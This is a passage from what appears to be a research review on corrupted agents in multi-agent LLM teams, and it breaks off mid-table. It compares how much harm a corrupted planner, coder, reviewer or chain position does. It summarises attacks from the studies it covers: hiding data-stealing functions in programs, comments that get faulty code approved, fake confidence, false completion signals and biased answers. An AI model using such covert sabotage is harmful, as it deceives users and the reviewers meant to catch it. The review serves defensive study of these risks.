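The models of influence have no term for an agent's job, but a planner, a coder and a reviewer with the same number of contacts can do very different amounts of damage. Two studies compared these jobs, and their results seem to conflict. Huang and colleagues found that teams wrote slightly worse programs when the corrupted agent gave the instructions than when it followed them. *Shadows in the Code* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that corrupted coders and testers were more dangerous than corrupted designers.

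### Corrupting the agent that gives instructions

Huang and colleagues ran a smaller test of other roles on the 164 Python problems. They rewrote the instructions of the agents that hand out work, the user in Camel and the product manager in MetaGPT. The product manager sets out what the program should do before the engineer writes it.

| Team | Score without corruption | Corrupted instructor | Corrupted coder | Gap |
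|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camel | 62.2 | 25.3 (user) | 29.3 (assistant) | 4.0 |
| MetaGPT | 50.0 | 22.0 (product manager) | 26.8 (engineer) | 4.8 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that agents that control the broader aspects of a task matter more. They suggest that Camel's assistant struggles to recognise harmful instructions because its job is to follow instructions.

The gaps are small, amounting to six or seven problems in Camel and eight in MetaGPT. If we treat the runs as independent, the standard error of the difference between two scores p₁ and p₂ on n problems is

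SE = √(p₁(1 − p₁) ÷ n + p₂(1 − p₂) ÷ n).

For Camel, this gives

√(0.253 × 0.747 ÷ 164 + 0.293 × 0.707 ÷ 164) = 0.049,

or 4.9 points, so the gap of 4.0 points is 0.8 standard errors. For MetaGPT, the standard error is 4.7 points and the gap is 1.0 standard errors. Averaging the two teams gives a gap of 4.4 points with a standard error of 3.4. If both roles were equally harmful, chance alone would produce an average gap at least this large about one time in five.

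The runs aren't independent, because the teams worked on the same problems each time, so comparing them problem by problem could be more sensitive. For MetaGPT, the gap of eight would be significant at the usual 5 percent level if the two runs had different outcomes on 12 problems or fewer, but the scores alone aren't enough to work out that number.

The comparison may also mix two methods. Huang and colleagues say this test used rewritten instructions, but the two scores for corrupted coders match those they report elsewhere for replaced messages. If the methods were mixed, the true gap may be larger, because code scores with GPT-3.5 across all six systems were 5.7 points higher when the experimenters rewrote the coder's instructions than when they replaced its messages.

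The ranking is therefore weak evidence. The evidence is much clearer that a corrupted instructor does about as much harm as a corrupted coder, which is surprising because the agent writing the program is uncorrupted in that case. A single GPT-3.5 agent solved 58.4 percent of these problems. Teams with a corrupted instructor solved less than half as many, so an uncorrupted coder did far worse with bad instructions than with none. Camel's assistant even had the original task in its prompt and could have worked from that.

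The Camel result can't separate planning from checking, because the user does both. Huang and colleagues separated the two roles in another test, using AgentVerse, which has a planner, a solver and a critic. They corrupted two agents at once and gave the team the 50 arithmetic problems.

| Corrupted agents | Score, replaced messages | Score, rewritten instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Solver | 20 | 16 |
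| Solver and critic | 14 | 14 |
| Solver and planner | 12 | 2 |

Each problem is worth two points. When messages were replaced, the team got one fewer right answer with the solver and planner corrupted than with the solver and critic corrupted. When instructions were rewritten, it got one right answer with the solver and planner corrupted and seven with the solver and critic corrupted. This is better evidence than the test on code that a corrupted planner is dangerous, but it covers few problems, and the solver was already corrupted.

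### Hiding a harmful function in a program

Wang and colleagues gave their corrupted agents a more specific goal. A user asked for an ordinary program, such as a body-mass calculator, and the corrupted agents tried to hide a harmful function in it, such as one that records what the user types. Combining 40 requests with 12 harmful functions gave 480 test cases. All the agents ran on GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o judged whether the finished program could carry out the harmful action. In a check on 407 other programs, its judgments matched those of human evaluators 86 percent of the time.

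The researchers sorted each team's agents into design, coding and testing phases. They then corrupted the agents in one phase, two phases or all three, for seven combinations in total. They used teams from MetaGPT, AgentVerse and ChatDev, which also imitates a software company.

| Framework | Most dangerous single phase | Least dangerous single phase | Highest success rate of any combination |
|---|---|---|---|
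| ChatDev | Testing | Design (close to zero) | 71% |
| MetaGPT | Coding | Design | 84% |
| AgentVerse | Coding | Design and testing, about equal | 45% |

ChatDev's 71 percent comes from corrupting the testing phase alone. In the other two frameworks, coding and testing were the most dangerous pair to corrupt, so the highest rate comes either from that pair or from coding alone.

MetaGPT offers the clearest comparison of planning and writing. Its design phase has three agents (a product manager, an architect and a project manager), while its coding phase has only an engineer. Corrupting the engineer was more dangerous than corrupting all three design agents.

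Wang and colleagues conclude that corruption in the later phases, coding and testing, is riskier in all three frameworks. This does not fully hold for AgentVerse, where corrupted testers were about as dangerous as corrupted designers. In ChatDev, the testing phase includes a programmer who revises the code, and the researchers corrupted this programmer along with the rest of the phase. The harm may therefore have come from the last agent to write code rather than from the agents that tested it.

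Corrupting all three phases was never the most dangerous option. In ChatDev, even corrupting coding and testing together was less effective than corrupting testing alone. Wang and colleagues offer two plausible but uncertain explanations. The first is that the testers retain what earlier agents produced, and harmful material from several agents is more likely to trigger the model's safety training. The second is that corrupted agents hesitate between the user's task and their secret one, and having more of them adds to the hesitation.

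The same study shows that the most dangerous agent to corrupt isn't always the best one to protect. In a separate experiment, none of the agents was corrupted, but the user asked for the harmful function. The researchers added safety instructions to different phases to see where they most improved the team's resistance. The best single phase to protect was testing in ChatDev, coding in AgentVerse and design in MetaGPT. Design was the least dangerous phase to corrupt in MetaGPT, but MetaGPT passes the user's request only to its first agent, so that agent is well placed to stop a harmful request before it reaches the others.

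### Can both results be right?

One study found the product manager more harmful than the engineer when corrupted, and the other found the reverse. Both tested MetaGPT, so a difference between frameworks can't fully explain the disagreement. The studies also differed in their models and goals. Huang and colleagues counted any program that failed its tests as damage, while Wang and colleagues counted only programs that contained a particular harmful function.

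This difference could reconcile the results. Suppose the planner in our software team specifies the wrong rule for sorting a list. The program fails if the coder follows the plan, and may well fail if the coder guesses at the intended rule instead. A bad plan can ruin a program in many ways, all of which lower the score. But if the attack is meant to put one particular hidden function in the program, a corrupted planner needs the coder to write it and the reviewer to leave it in. A corrupted coder can write the function itself, and if the corrupted agent is the last to edit the program, no other agent can remove the function.

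Harmful code and poor quality seem to be separate kinds of damage. Wang and colleagues found that corrupted and sound teams wrote programs of similar quality, judged by whether the programs were complete, ran and matched the user's request. A corrupted team could therefore hide a harmful function in most of its programs and barely lose any points on a test of correctness.

However, the results could differ because one fault looks harmful and the other only looks like a mistake. An uncorrupted coder has a reason to refuse a design document that asks for a function to record keystrokes, but not one that contains the wrong sorting rule. The coder's safety training, rather than the designers' early position, might then explain why corrupted designers do badly as attackers in the study by Wang and colleagues.

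Nöther and colleagues provide some evidence from a simulated software company. Their published rates are consistent with the following counts of successful attempts to get another agent to carry out a harmful action.

| Corrupted agent | Actions targeting the programmer, out of 18 | All actions | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | 15 | 39 of 52 | 75% |
| Designer | 4 | 14 of 55 | 25% |
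| Reviewer | 5 | 12 of 55 | 22% |
| Programmer | Excluded | 7 of 37 | 19% |
| Tester | 5 | 9 of 55 | 16% |
| File manager | 1 | 4 of 52 | 8% |

The programmer usually did what the chief executive asked, so an uncorrupted programmer doesn't reliably refuse a harmful request. Refusal is therefore an incomplete explanation at best, though programmers may be more likely to refuse a designer than a chief executive.

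The table also separates two jobs that "planner" can mean, the designer who drafts the plan and the chief executive who hands out the tasks. A corrupted designer did little more harm than a corrupted reviewer, a difference of only two actions. Being able to give orders mattered far more than writing the plan, although the chief executive is also the hub of this team.

The success of a specific fault may depend on whether the corrupted agent can still act after its sound colleagues have removed the fault, rather than simply on how late its role comes. This could explain the chief executive's success, since it acts throughout the project and can ask for the harmful function again if the programmer leaves it out. ChatDev's second programmer can also change the code after others have worked on it, while MetaGPT's designers do most of their work before the engineer starts. The explanation fits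 all three cases, but none of the experiments isolates this factor.

The programmer's low rate doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues, because the table omits the most obvious way a programmer can do harm, writing the harmful code itself.

A corrupted planner can also do damage by ending the work early. *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* describes a team of ten agents in which the planner falsely signaled that the task was complete. The attack counted as successful if the team carried out less than half of its plan, which happened in 81 to 86 percent of cases, depending on the model. Checks late in the process don't help if the planner can end the work before they happen.

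A better experiment would corrupt the planner, coder and reviewer of the same team in turn and give each of them the same three goals:

- make the program fail its tests
- include a specific but harmless feature, such as an unnecessary line of text
- include a specific harmful function

The experimenters would score every program for correctness and for whether it achieves the corrupted agent's goal. If the first explanation is right, the planner should do the most damage on the first goal and the coder on the other two. If the planner succeeds with the harmless feature but not with the harmful function, refusals are the better explanation. If the same role does the most damage on all three goals, neither explanation works, and the original disagreement probably comes from the models or the prompts.

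The experiment would also need more problems than the 164 that Huang and colleagues used. It would take about 1,250 independent problems for each role to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference between scores of 25 and 30 percent.

### What does a corrupted reviewer cost when the coder is sound?

A corrupted reviewer can approve everything, reject good work or ask for harmful changes. The cost depends heavily on which of these it does.

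A team whose reviewer approves everything is effectively a team without a reviewer. *Analyzing Code Injection Attacks on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Development* (Bowers, Khapre and Kalita, 2025) compared a team of a coder and a tester with one that also had a reviewer between them, using the same 164 Python problems as Huang and colleagues. The researchers never corrupted the reviewer, but the difference between the two teams gives an estimate of how much damage an all-approving reviewer would do.

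In one condition, the coder's programs reached the other agents unaltered. In another, the researchers added a data-stealing function to every program the coder wrote, so the team behaved as if its coder were corrupted. The table shows percentages.

| Model | Accuracy without reviewer | Accuracy with reviewer | Inserted function survives without reviewer | Inserted function survives with reviewer |
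|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 95.9 | 95.3 | 100 | 6.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 30.1 | 32.1 | 100 | 95.1 |
| Code Llama 7B | 23.0 | 24.8 | 100 | 95.7 |

Losing the reviewer did not change accuracy by more than the margin of error when the coder was uncorrupted. When the coder's programs contained the harmful function, losing the reviewer reduced the GPT-4.1 mini team's protection by 93 points. The reduction was only about 5 points for the two small models, because their reviewers already missed the function nearly every time.

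A reviewer that approves everything should therefore do little harm by itself if the coder is sound and the request is harmless. It becomes dangerous when there is something it should reject, such as the forbidden requests that Safin and colleagues gave their email team.

An uncorrupted reviewer protects against this kind of fault much better than an uncorrupted tester. When Bowers and colleagues inserted the function only once, into the coder's first program, it survived 92.5 percent of the time in the GPT-4.1 mini team that had only a tester. Adding a reviewer cut this to 1.4 percent. The tester runs the program to see whether it solves the problem, and a program with a hidden function can still solve it. In the teams running on the two weaker models, the function survived only 24 to 27 percent of the time with a tester alone, probably because their programs failed the tests more often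 and the function was lost when the coder rewrote them.

A reviewer that rejects sound work does a different kind of damage. Bowers and colleagues limited their teams to three rounds of review and three of testing. They found that extra rounds made the teams with small models less accurate, but not the GPT-4.1 mini team. A reviewer that kept rejecting good programs would probably harm a weak coder more than a strong one, though it would waste time and money in either case. This is an inference, because the reviewers in these tests were not corrupted.

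Nöther and colleagues tested a corrupted reviewer that asked for harmful changes. With sound colleagues, it achieved its goal in 12 of 55 cases (22 percent). A reviewer's requests can look routine because its job is to suggest improvements. In one example, the reviewer of a simple game kept recommending an error-reporting system and named outside software libraries that could provide it. The chief executive agent passed this on as a task, and the programmer added a library the user had never asked for.

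The 22 percent figure measures how often the reviewer brought about a harmful action, not how many points the team lost on its real task. None of these experiments measures how much accuracy a team loses when its coder is uncorrupted and its reviewer is trying to ruin the program. The closest is the AgentVerse test, where the solver was already corrupted and corrupting the critic as well lowered the score by 2 or 6 points. *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* reports that teams accepted false approvals from a reviewer and a critic in 79 to 83 percent of cases, but those attacks also included a false plan, so they don't isolate the reviewer's effect.

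Corrupting the coder can also mislead an uncorrupted reviewer, because the reviewer must read the coder's work. Bowers and colleagues replaced the reviewer with an agent that checked the final program only for security problems. With GPT-4.1 mini, it caught the plain version of the harmful function every time. When the program also contained misleading examples of safe and unsafe code, it missed the function 72 percent of the time. Huang and colleagues found that a comment saying a bug had been corrected was enough to get the faulty program accepted in all six of their systems.

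## Does corruption do more harm early or late in a chain?

Planners usually work before coders, so an experiment that compares the two jobs also compares an early position with a later one. In the software teams where corrupted coders and testers did more damage than corrupted designers, it is therefore unclear how much of the difference came from the job and how much from the position. Chataigner and colleagues avoid this problem by giving five identical agents the same task, so that only their positions differ.

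### Five identical agents and one biased answer

Each agent reads a short profile of a person from one of three public datasets, answers a true-or-false question about them and justifies the answer in at most 50 words. Depending on the dataset, the question is whether the person earns more than $50,000, whether a defendant will reoffend within two years (the COMPAS dataset), or whether a diabetes patient will be back in hospital within 30 days.

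The researchers corrupt an agent by replacing its answer with "true" for every man and "false" for every woman, regardless of the rest of the profile. They justify the answer with a crude stereotype. On the income question, for example, the justification is that the candidate can't earn that much because she is a woman.

| Network | How the agents answer | Final answer | What the researchers corrupt |
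|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | All five answer alone, then revise twice after reading the other four | Majority vote | One to four agents, in the first or second round |
| Mesh | The same, but each agent reads only three others | Majority vote | One to four agents, in the first or second round |
| Star | The hub answers, the four leaves reply, the hub answers again | Hub | The hub's first answer, or one to four leaves |
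| Chain | Agents 1 to 5 answer in turn, each reading only the answer before its own | Agent 5 | Any one of agents 1 to 4 |
| Loop | As in the chain, but agent 1 then reads agent 5's answer and revises its own | Agent 1 | Any one agent's first answer |

The five agents in each team all run on the same model. The researchers tested teams using two Gemma 4 models (12B and 26B), Qwen3-8B, and two Qwen3.5 models (9B and 35B). They also ran Qwen3-8B in a "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before answering.

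Each setup was run five times, and each corrupted run was compared with an uncorrupted run that used the same random seed. Between uncorrupted runs, chance changed almost no decisions for the Gemma models or for Qwen3-8B with thinking turned off. For Qwen3.5-9B, chance changed 16 to 39 percent of decisions in the chain and the loop, about as many as corruption did, so that model's results are weak evidence about the effect of position.

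### Later corruption changed more answers in the chain

Decision divergence was generally higher the later the corrupted agent came in the chain. With Gemma 4 26B, it was 17 percent when the researchers corrupted agent 1 and 30 percent when they corrupted agent 4.

The 17 percent figure is an average over agents 2 to 5, while the 30 percent figure covers only agent 5, which gives the team's answer. Changes usually faded from one agent to the next, and faded fastest in the Gemma models. Corrupting agent 1 therefore probably changed the team's answer in fewer than 17 percent of cases.

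A rough calculation shows how large the difference could be. If corruption always changes 30 percent of the next agent's answers, and each further handoff preserves a fixed share of those changes, that share must be about 63 percent to match the measured average of 17 percent.

| Corrupted agent | Changed answers per 100 cases, all later agents | Average divergence of later agents | Change in the final answer |
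|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68 | 17% | 7% |
| 2 | 61 | 20% | 12% |
| 3 | 49 | 24% | 19% |
| 4 | 30 | 30% | 30% |

Only the averages for agents 1 and 4 match measurements, and the rest of the table follows from the assumption. Early corruption exposes more agents to the error, so it changes more answers in total, but it also leaves more agents to correct the error before the last one answers. If only the final answer matters, early corruption does less harm than late corruption here.

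In networks that vote, the average change across agents can also differ from the change in the final answer. With four corrupted agents in the mesh's second round, individual Qwen3-8B agents changed 10 percent of their decisions, but the majority vote changed only 5 percent of the time.

How much divergence rises when corruption comes later in the chain depends on the task. For Gemma 4 26B, moving the corruption from agent 1 to agent 4 raised divergence from 19 to 40 percent on COMPAS and from 22 to 38 percent on the diabetes question. On the income question, divergence rose only from about 10 to 12 percent, assuming the three datasets count equally in the overall average. With Qwen3-8B on COMPAS, however, later corruption led to less divergence.

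Another irregularity appeared with Qwen3-8B, where corrupting agent 1 changed about 25 percent of agent 2's answers, while corrupting agent 2 changed 32 percent of agent 3's. Chataigner and colleagues point out that agents 2 and 3 were equally close to the corruption. The two agents also read the same profile, instructions and biased message, so most of the gap presumably comes from the uncorrupted runs, in which they had read different messages and so gave different baseline answers.

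Each agent reads only the previous answer, so a corrupted agent that always gives the same biased answer erases everything the earlier agents contributed. Corrupting agent 2 in a chain of five is therefore practically the same as corrupting agent 1 in a chain of four. The experiment measures how the damage depends on the number of agents that follow the corrupted one. It can't show whether reading several sound answers first would make a corrupted agent more harmful.

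### Why the loop's last step diverges less

In the loop, agent 1 gives the final answer after rereading the profile, its own first answer and agent 5's message. This final answer diverged less than agent 5's answer in the chain, for every model and every corrupted position. The loop adds one more chance to correct the error, and unless agent 1 is the corrupted agent, its first answer was written before the corruption.

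In the loop, however, corrupting agent 4 did more damage than corrupting agent 5, the position closest to the end. With Qwen3-8B, corrupting agent 4 changed 28 percent of the final answers, compared with 14 percent for agent 5. Chataigner and colleagues suggest that agent 1 can recognise and resist an openly sexist message from agent 5. If the message comes from agent 4 instead, agent 5 may adopt its conclusion and justify it in more ordinary terms, which are harder to reject.

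The agents' written justifications make this plausible. On the income question, some agents rejected gender as a reason but still reversed their decision about a woman, now calling her education and capital gains insufficient evidence. An agent that read such a justification would find nothing sexist in it. But the researchers looked at star and loop cases in which the answer had already shifted toward the bias, and they didn't trace this rewording from agent 4 through agent 5 to agent 1.

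### In the star, the earlier message does more harm

In a star, early corruption does more harm than late corruption, the reverse of the usual pattern in a chain. With Qwen3-8B, replacing the hub's opening answer changed about 27 percent of the leaves' answers and 22 percent of the hub's final answers. The leaves answer just before the hub's final decision, but corrupting one, two or three of them changed almost none of the hub's final answers, and corrupting all four changed about 13.5 percent.

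The 22 and 13.5 percent figures both measure changes in the hub's final answer, so comparing them avoids the problem of averaging over different agents. In the other models, a corrupted hub also did more damage than corrupted leaves. For both Gemma models, one to three corrupted leaves again had almost no effect on the final answer.

The last agent in a chain and the hub of a star both decide right after receiving the corrupted message. The chain's last agent has no other message to compare it with, while the hub has three uncorrupted replies and its own first answer. Late corruption is therefore most dangerous when the deciding agent hears from only one other agent. The hub loses most of its protection when the researchers corrupt its opening answer, because all four leaves have read the biased message and the hub's record contains the biased answer as its own.

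The fully connected and mesh networks changed little with one to three corrupted agents, but with four, divergence for Qwen3-8B reached 12 percent in the fully connected network and 10 percent in the mesh. Agents whose answers the researchers replaced in the second round were less likely to give a changed answer in the next round than those corrupted in the first. Chataigner and colleagues suggest that having an earlier, sound answer on record protected the agents corrupted later.

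### Changed answers are not always biased answers

Qwen3-8B's changed decisions moved towards the bias. Gemma 4 12B changed many decisions in the chain and the loop, but in no consistent direction. Gemma 4 26B, which produced the rise from 17 to 30 percent, tended to do the opposite of what the corrupted message recommended.

In a control experiment with Qwen3-8B, the corrupted agent gave random answers with justifications that didn't mention gender. These messages often changed more decisions than the biased ones did, but the changes didn't follow the stereotype. Any unexpected message can evidently change the team's decisions, but its content determines which way they move.

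How much harm this represents depends on the measure. Accuracy stayed fairly stable throughout, so the study offers little evidence that late corruption causes a larger accuracy drop. Fairness, which the researchers measured by comparing how often the team correctly answered "true" for men and for women, changed much more. In the Qwen3-8B chain, corruption widened the gap by as much as 70 percentage points, compared with 61 in the loop and 25 in the fully connected network. In the Gemma 4 12B chain, corrupting agent 4 changed up to 20 percent of the final answers but had little effect on the gap, so this measure can also miss changes.

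All five models were small, with downloadable weights, and the bias was deliberately blatant. A stronger model might reject it more often, but a real saboteur would probably choose a more convincing argument.

### When can later agents correct an early error?

Hsu, Ku and Chen (2026), in *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, found a similar fading effect with larger commercial models. They built chains of three agents from GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agents rated, from −1 to +1, whether each of 32 Taiwanese officials should lose their post in a recall vote. All three agents had the same official evidence, but only the first saw ten real social media comments, most of which favoured recall.

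The comments moved the first agent's judgment by 0.171 towards recall. The shift fell to 0.105 at the second agent and 0.078 at the third, less than half its original size. When an agent received a judgment that differed from the one it would reach from the evidence alone, it changed that judgment 42 percent of the time. On average, the agents moved the judgment about a quarter of the way back towards their own.

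Hsu and colleagues didn't expose the last agent alone, so they didn't measure the effect of late entry directly. If the comments moved the last agent as much as they moved the first, the final judgment would shift by about 0.17 instead of 0.08. The true difference could be smaller, because the last agent would also see a sound judgment from its predecessor.

In both studies, every agent could redo the whole task. Many real chains divide the work, and later agents may never see the original material. In *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters. Four agents solved arithmetic problems by extracting the facts, setting up the calculation, computing the result and formatting the answer. The researchers inserted a wrong step and a wrong answer into the first agent's output.

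With the model Phi-4, the error lowered the share of solved problems from 83.3 to 19.2 percent when each later agent saw only its predecessor's output. When the three later agents could also read the original problem, the share fell from 82.5 to 58.3 percent, so the loss shrank from 64 points to 24 even though the error entered at the same place. Showing the problem to only the agent right after the error produced most of the benefit. Seeing all the earlier messages was no substitute for seeing the original problem, because those messages contained the error.

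Access to the evidence doesn't guarantee a correction. In experiments by Gong and colleagues, the second agents had the relevant documents and still adopted many wrong drafts. But an agent without the evidence can only judge whether the message looks plausible, and each handoff can make a false message look more plausible.

*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) followed this process in a team that writes financial reports. A researcher extracts figures from company filings, an analyst calculates changes and ratios, a writer turns them into prose, and a reviewer checks the report without seeing the filings. Singh and Pawar changed 346 figures immediately after the researcher's step. GPT-4o, an outside judge without access to the source documents, flagged 72.0 percent of the errors at that point but only 50.9 percent in the final report. By then, the analyst might have used a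 wrong cost figure to calculate a growth rate, and the writer might have put that rate into a sentence about supply problems.

Without checks, 60.7 percent of the false figures remained at the end. Automatically comparing figures with the source after every handoff cut this to 16.2 percent, while the same check run only at the end left 58.4 percent. The final check could not correct the errors it found, so its poor result is partly due to the design. Still, the first check alone caught 75.4 percent of the errors, which supports checking figures before other agents build on them.

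Singh and Pawar planted every error at the start, so their results don't show that an early error is worse than a late one. About 39 percent of the planted figures disappeared even without checks. If the reviewer had inserted a false figure into the finished report, no later agent could have removed it. But a false figure that enters early can also distort the growth rates and explanations derived from it, so early errors that survive may do more damage.

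In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, losing a late message did more harm than losing an early one on one group of tasks. Sequential and hierarchical teams never succeeded when the evidence failed to reach the agent that checks or decides, but they still succeeded 34.7 to 75.9 percent of the time when an earlier message with a tool's results went missing. The two messages carry different information, so timing may not explain the whole gap.

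A single model's reasoning shows a similar pattern. *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2025) describes an experiment that planted wrong numbers in the steps of Qwen2.5-7B's solutions to arithmetic problems. An error in the last of four steps lowered accuracy by 51.69 percent, compared with 14.64 percent for an error in the second. The paper attributes this to the model becoming more committed to its reasoning as it nears the answer. A simpler explanation is that the model has no steps left in which to fix an error in the last one.

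### Why do so many real failures start early?

Studies of ordinary failures often trace them to early steps. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2025) reports that most failures that a team couldn't recover from began with a flawed plan in the first step. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) analyses 95 failed runs and finds a median of five recorded handoffs or steps between the original error and its first visible symptom.

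This is consistent with the chain experiments, because the first step can cause most failures by going wrong most often. In the 2025 study, GPT-4o made planning errors in 11 to 40 percent of cases, depending on the questions. Suppose a planner makes 30 errors in 100 tasks and the team repairs 20 of them, while the last agent makes 5 errors that nobody repairs. The planner then causes 10 of the 15 failures, even though an error by the last agent is three times as likely to ruin the result.

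Records of failed runs also leave out early errors that the team repaired, so they can't show how often repair works. In this example, a developer worried about ordinary mistakes has more reason to focus on the planner, but an attacker who can corrupt either agent would do better to choose the last one.

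## Do more connections protect a team or spread the damage?

The last agent in a chain receives messages from only one other agent, so if that agent is corrupted, no other agent contradicts it. Extra connections would let the last agent receive messages from uncorrupted agents too, but they could also let the corrupted agent reach more agents. *NetSafe* (Yu et al., first released in 2024 and published in 2025) concluded that less connected teams are safer, but several later studies found densely connected teams among the least affected.

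### The early result

Yu and colleagues built teams of six GPT-4o mini agents. Each agent answered a question alone, then revised its answer in nine further turns after reading its neighbours' answers and reasons. They instructed one attacker to defend a wrong answer as its own view and to explain why the other agents were mistaken. The questions were 153 true-or-false statements of fact, 127 common-sense questions and 113 mathematics problems.

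The teams never produced a joint answer, so the score is the average accuracy of the uncorrupted agents. The table shows how many points lower that score was after ten turns than in the same network without an attacker.

| Network | Links | Sound agents linked to the attacker | Facts | Common sense | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 5 | 1 | 9.5 | 0.4 | 3.9 |
| Loop | 6 | 2 | 13.7 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
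| Binary tree | 5 | 2 | 17.6 | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| "Star" | 10 | 5 | 26.1 | 13.1 | 4.6 |
| Fully connected | 15 | 5 | 13.1 | 5.5 | 3.5 |

The paper's headline figure, a 29.7 percent decline, is the star network's result on facts. It differs from the 26.1 points here because it compares the agents' tenth answers with their first.

The star network in Yu and colleagues' study probably has extra links between its outer agents. They report each network's efficiency, which is the average of 1 ÷ distance over all pairs of agents. A plain star of six agents has an efficiency of 0.667, but they report 0.833, which fits a hub whose five outer agents also form a ring. The attacker sat at the hub of the star, the root of the tree and one end of the chain.

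These results only partly support the claim that connections are dangerous. The fully connected team has the most links, yet it lost about half as much as the star on facts and less than any other team on mathematics. Yu and colleagues also found that the rank correlation between efficiency and final score, which can range from −1 to 1, averaged 0.07 over the three sets of questions, so better-connected networks did not consistently do worse.

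Changing the model made more difference than changing the network. With Claude 3 Haiku, the uncorrupted agents' accuracy on factual questions fell from 76–79 percent to 28.6 percent in the chain, 18.9 percent in the fully connected team and 9.4 percent in the star, all below the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

### Who gets the extra links?

Two comparisons in the table help separate the good and bad effects of connections. Turning the chain into a loop adds one link, between the attacker and the agent at the far end. The attacker then has two neighbours instead of one, and the loss on facts rises from 9.5 to 13.7 points. Turning the star with a ring into a fully connected network adds five links, all between uncorrupted agents. The attacker is still linked to every agent, but each uncorrupted agent is now linked to four other uncorrupted agents instead of two, and the loss halves.

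The opinion model that Abedini and colleagues used nearly reproduces the order of the losses on facts and common sense, but not on mathematics, where the networks differ by less than two points. With ψ = 0.5 and equal attention, as before, the attacker's average share of the sound agents' opinions is 0.07 in the chain, 0.15 in the loop, 0.17 in both the tree and the fully connected team, and 0.25 in the star with a ring. It would be 0.50 in a plain star.

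The ring may also explain why moving the attacker from the hub to the edge helped so little, since it gives an attacker on the edge two neighbours to persuade besides the hub, which a plain star would not. On common-sense questions, the uncorrupted agents scored 53.5 percent with the attacker at the hub and 55.5 percent with it on the edge.

Links between sound agents protect a fully connected team less well when there are more attackers. With one attacker among the six agents, the team lost 13.1 points on facts and 3.5 on mathematics; with two, it lost 35.0 and 15.9. The chain's losses rose much less, from 9.5 to 12.3 points on facts and from 3.9 to 4.9 on mathematics. The numbering of agents in one of the paper's examples suggests that the two attackers were next to each other at the end of the chain. If so, still only one sound agent was directly linked to an attacker.

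The fully connected team looks fairly safe with one corrupted agent but almost as bad as the star with two. A study that doesn't vary the number of corrupted agents therefore can't settle whether dense connections protect a team.

### When a good answer needs to spread

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, tested arbitrary faults, which computer scientists call Byzantine faults, in teams of seven agents. In the main comparison, the six "malicious" agents were weaker models that often got the questions wrong, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo working alongside GPT-4o mini. They had no particular false claim to defend.

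The middle columns below show the average accuracy of all seven agents before and after they exchanged answers. The last column comes from a separate test in which only the sound agent started with the right answer. Each agent then copied any neighbour that was more confident, with confidence measured from the model's internal activity.

| Network | Mathematics | Safety questions | Agents right after copying |
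|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 63% to 69% | 23% to 46% | 3 of 7 |
| Tree | 67% to 76% | 33% to 44% | 4 of 7 |
| Fully connected | 63% to 81% | 27% to 74% | 7 of 7 |
| Star with a sound leaf | 71% to 74% | 23% to 34% | 2 of 7 |
| Star with a sound hub | 64% to 87% | 34% to 94% | 7 of 7 |

Connections spread whichever answer the agents find more credible. Dense connections helped in this experiment because that was usually the right answer, which came from the sound agent. In the copying test, the number of agents that ended up with the right answer matches the number made up of the sound agent and its direct contacts.

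The evidence is thin because each task had only ten questions. Zheng and colleagues chose them because strong models usually answered them correctly and weak ones often didn't. Testing a team with six hostile and persuasive members would be very different.

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, showed that the advantage is fragile. They gave an adversary answers from a weak model and had it report complete confidence in them. The other six agents, four strong and two weak, used a rule that favours confident neighbours, like Zheng and colleagues' rule. But this rule relied on each agent's own report of its confidence. The table shows the change in the average agent's accuracy, in points. The sparser network is designed to stay connected even after agents discard suspicious messages.

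| Questions | Sparser network | Random network | Fully connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 100 problems | −8.7 | −17.5 | −10.4 |
| Common sense, 30 questions | −32.4 | −48.5 | −54.7 |
| MATH-500 | −2.8 | −9.3 | −11.1 |
| Five common-sense sets | −7.0 | −11.8 | −12.0 |
| AIME 2025 | −39.5 | −61.0 | −61.9 |

The fully connected team lost the most on four of the five sets. Lee and colleagues then had each agent score its neighbours' answers and discard up to three that it rated below its own. With this change, the networks differed by less than three points on every set, and none lost more than three points. The agents' method of deciding which answers to trust therefore mattered far more than the number of neighbours they had.

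A stronger model did not make the confidence rule reliable. Four sound agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol solved every problem in a set from the HMMT mathematics competition when they worked alone. After they exchanged answers with three adversaries under the confidence rule, a majority of the four was right on only 10 percent of the problems, in both the sparser and the fully connected network. When the agents scored the answers themselves, a majority was right on 93.3 percent in both networks.

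Lee and colleagues also tested teams of seven with one, two and three adversaries. When agents did their own scoring, the sound majority in the fully connected team was right on 86.7, 83.3 and 93.3 percent of 30 problems, respectively. These results look much better than *NetSafe*'s with two attackers, but each additional adversary replaced a weak agent, so the four strong agents always remained. The adversaries also repeated weak answers instead of arguing for them.

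### Is the corruption a persuasive claim or a wrong answer?

One explanation for the conflicting results is that agents in dense networks spread persuasive claims but outvote or ignore isolated mistakes. This fits *NetSafe*, where the attackers argued for their answers, and Zheng and colleagues' study, where the weak models didn't. It also fits *ResMAS*, where the errors were random and more links generally made teams more resilient. But these studies differ in much more than the content of the messages.

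Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the Mole?*, varied the content but kept the teams the same. They put one covert saboteur at a random position in each of three kinds of team, all running on GPT-4o mini. In the decentralized team, equal agents discussed the task and voted. In the centralized team, a coordinator handed out the work and a validator checked it. The layered team had an analyst at the top, solvers in the middle and a validator at the bottom.

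The saboteur could present fabricated facts as common knowledge, defend a plausible but worse solution, or gradually shift the discussion to a different question. The table shows the accuracy drop in points, averaged over six sets of 100 questions.

| Team | Fabricated facts | Inferior solution | Shifted question |
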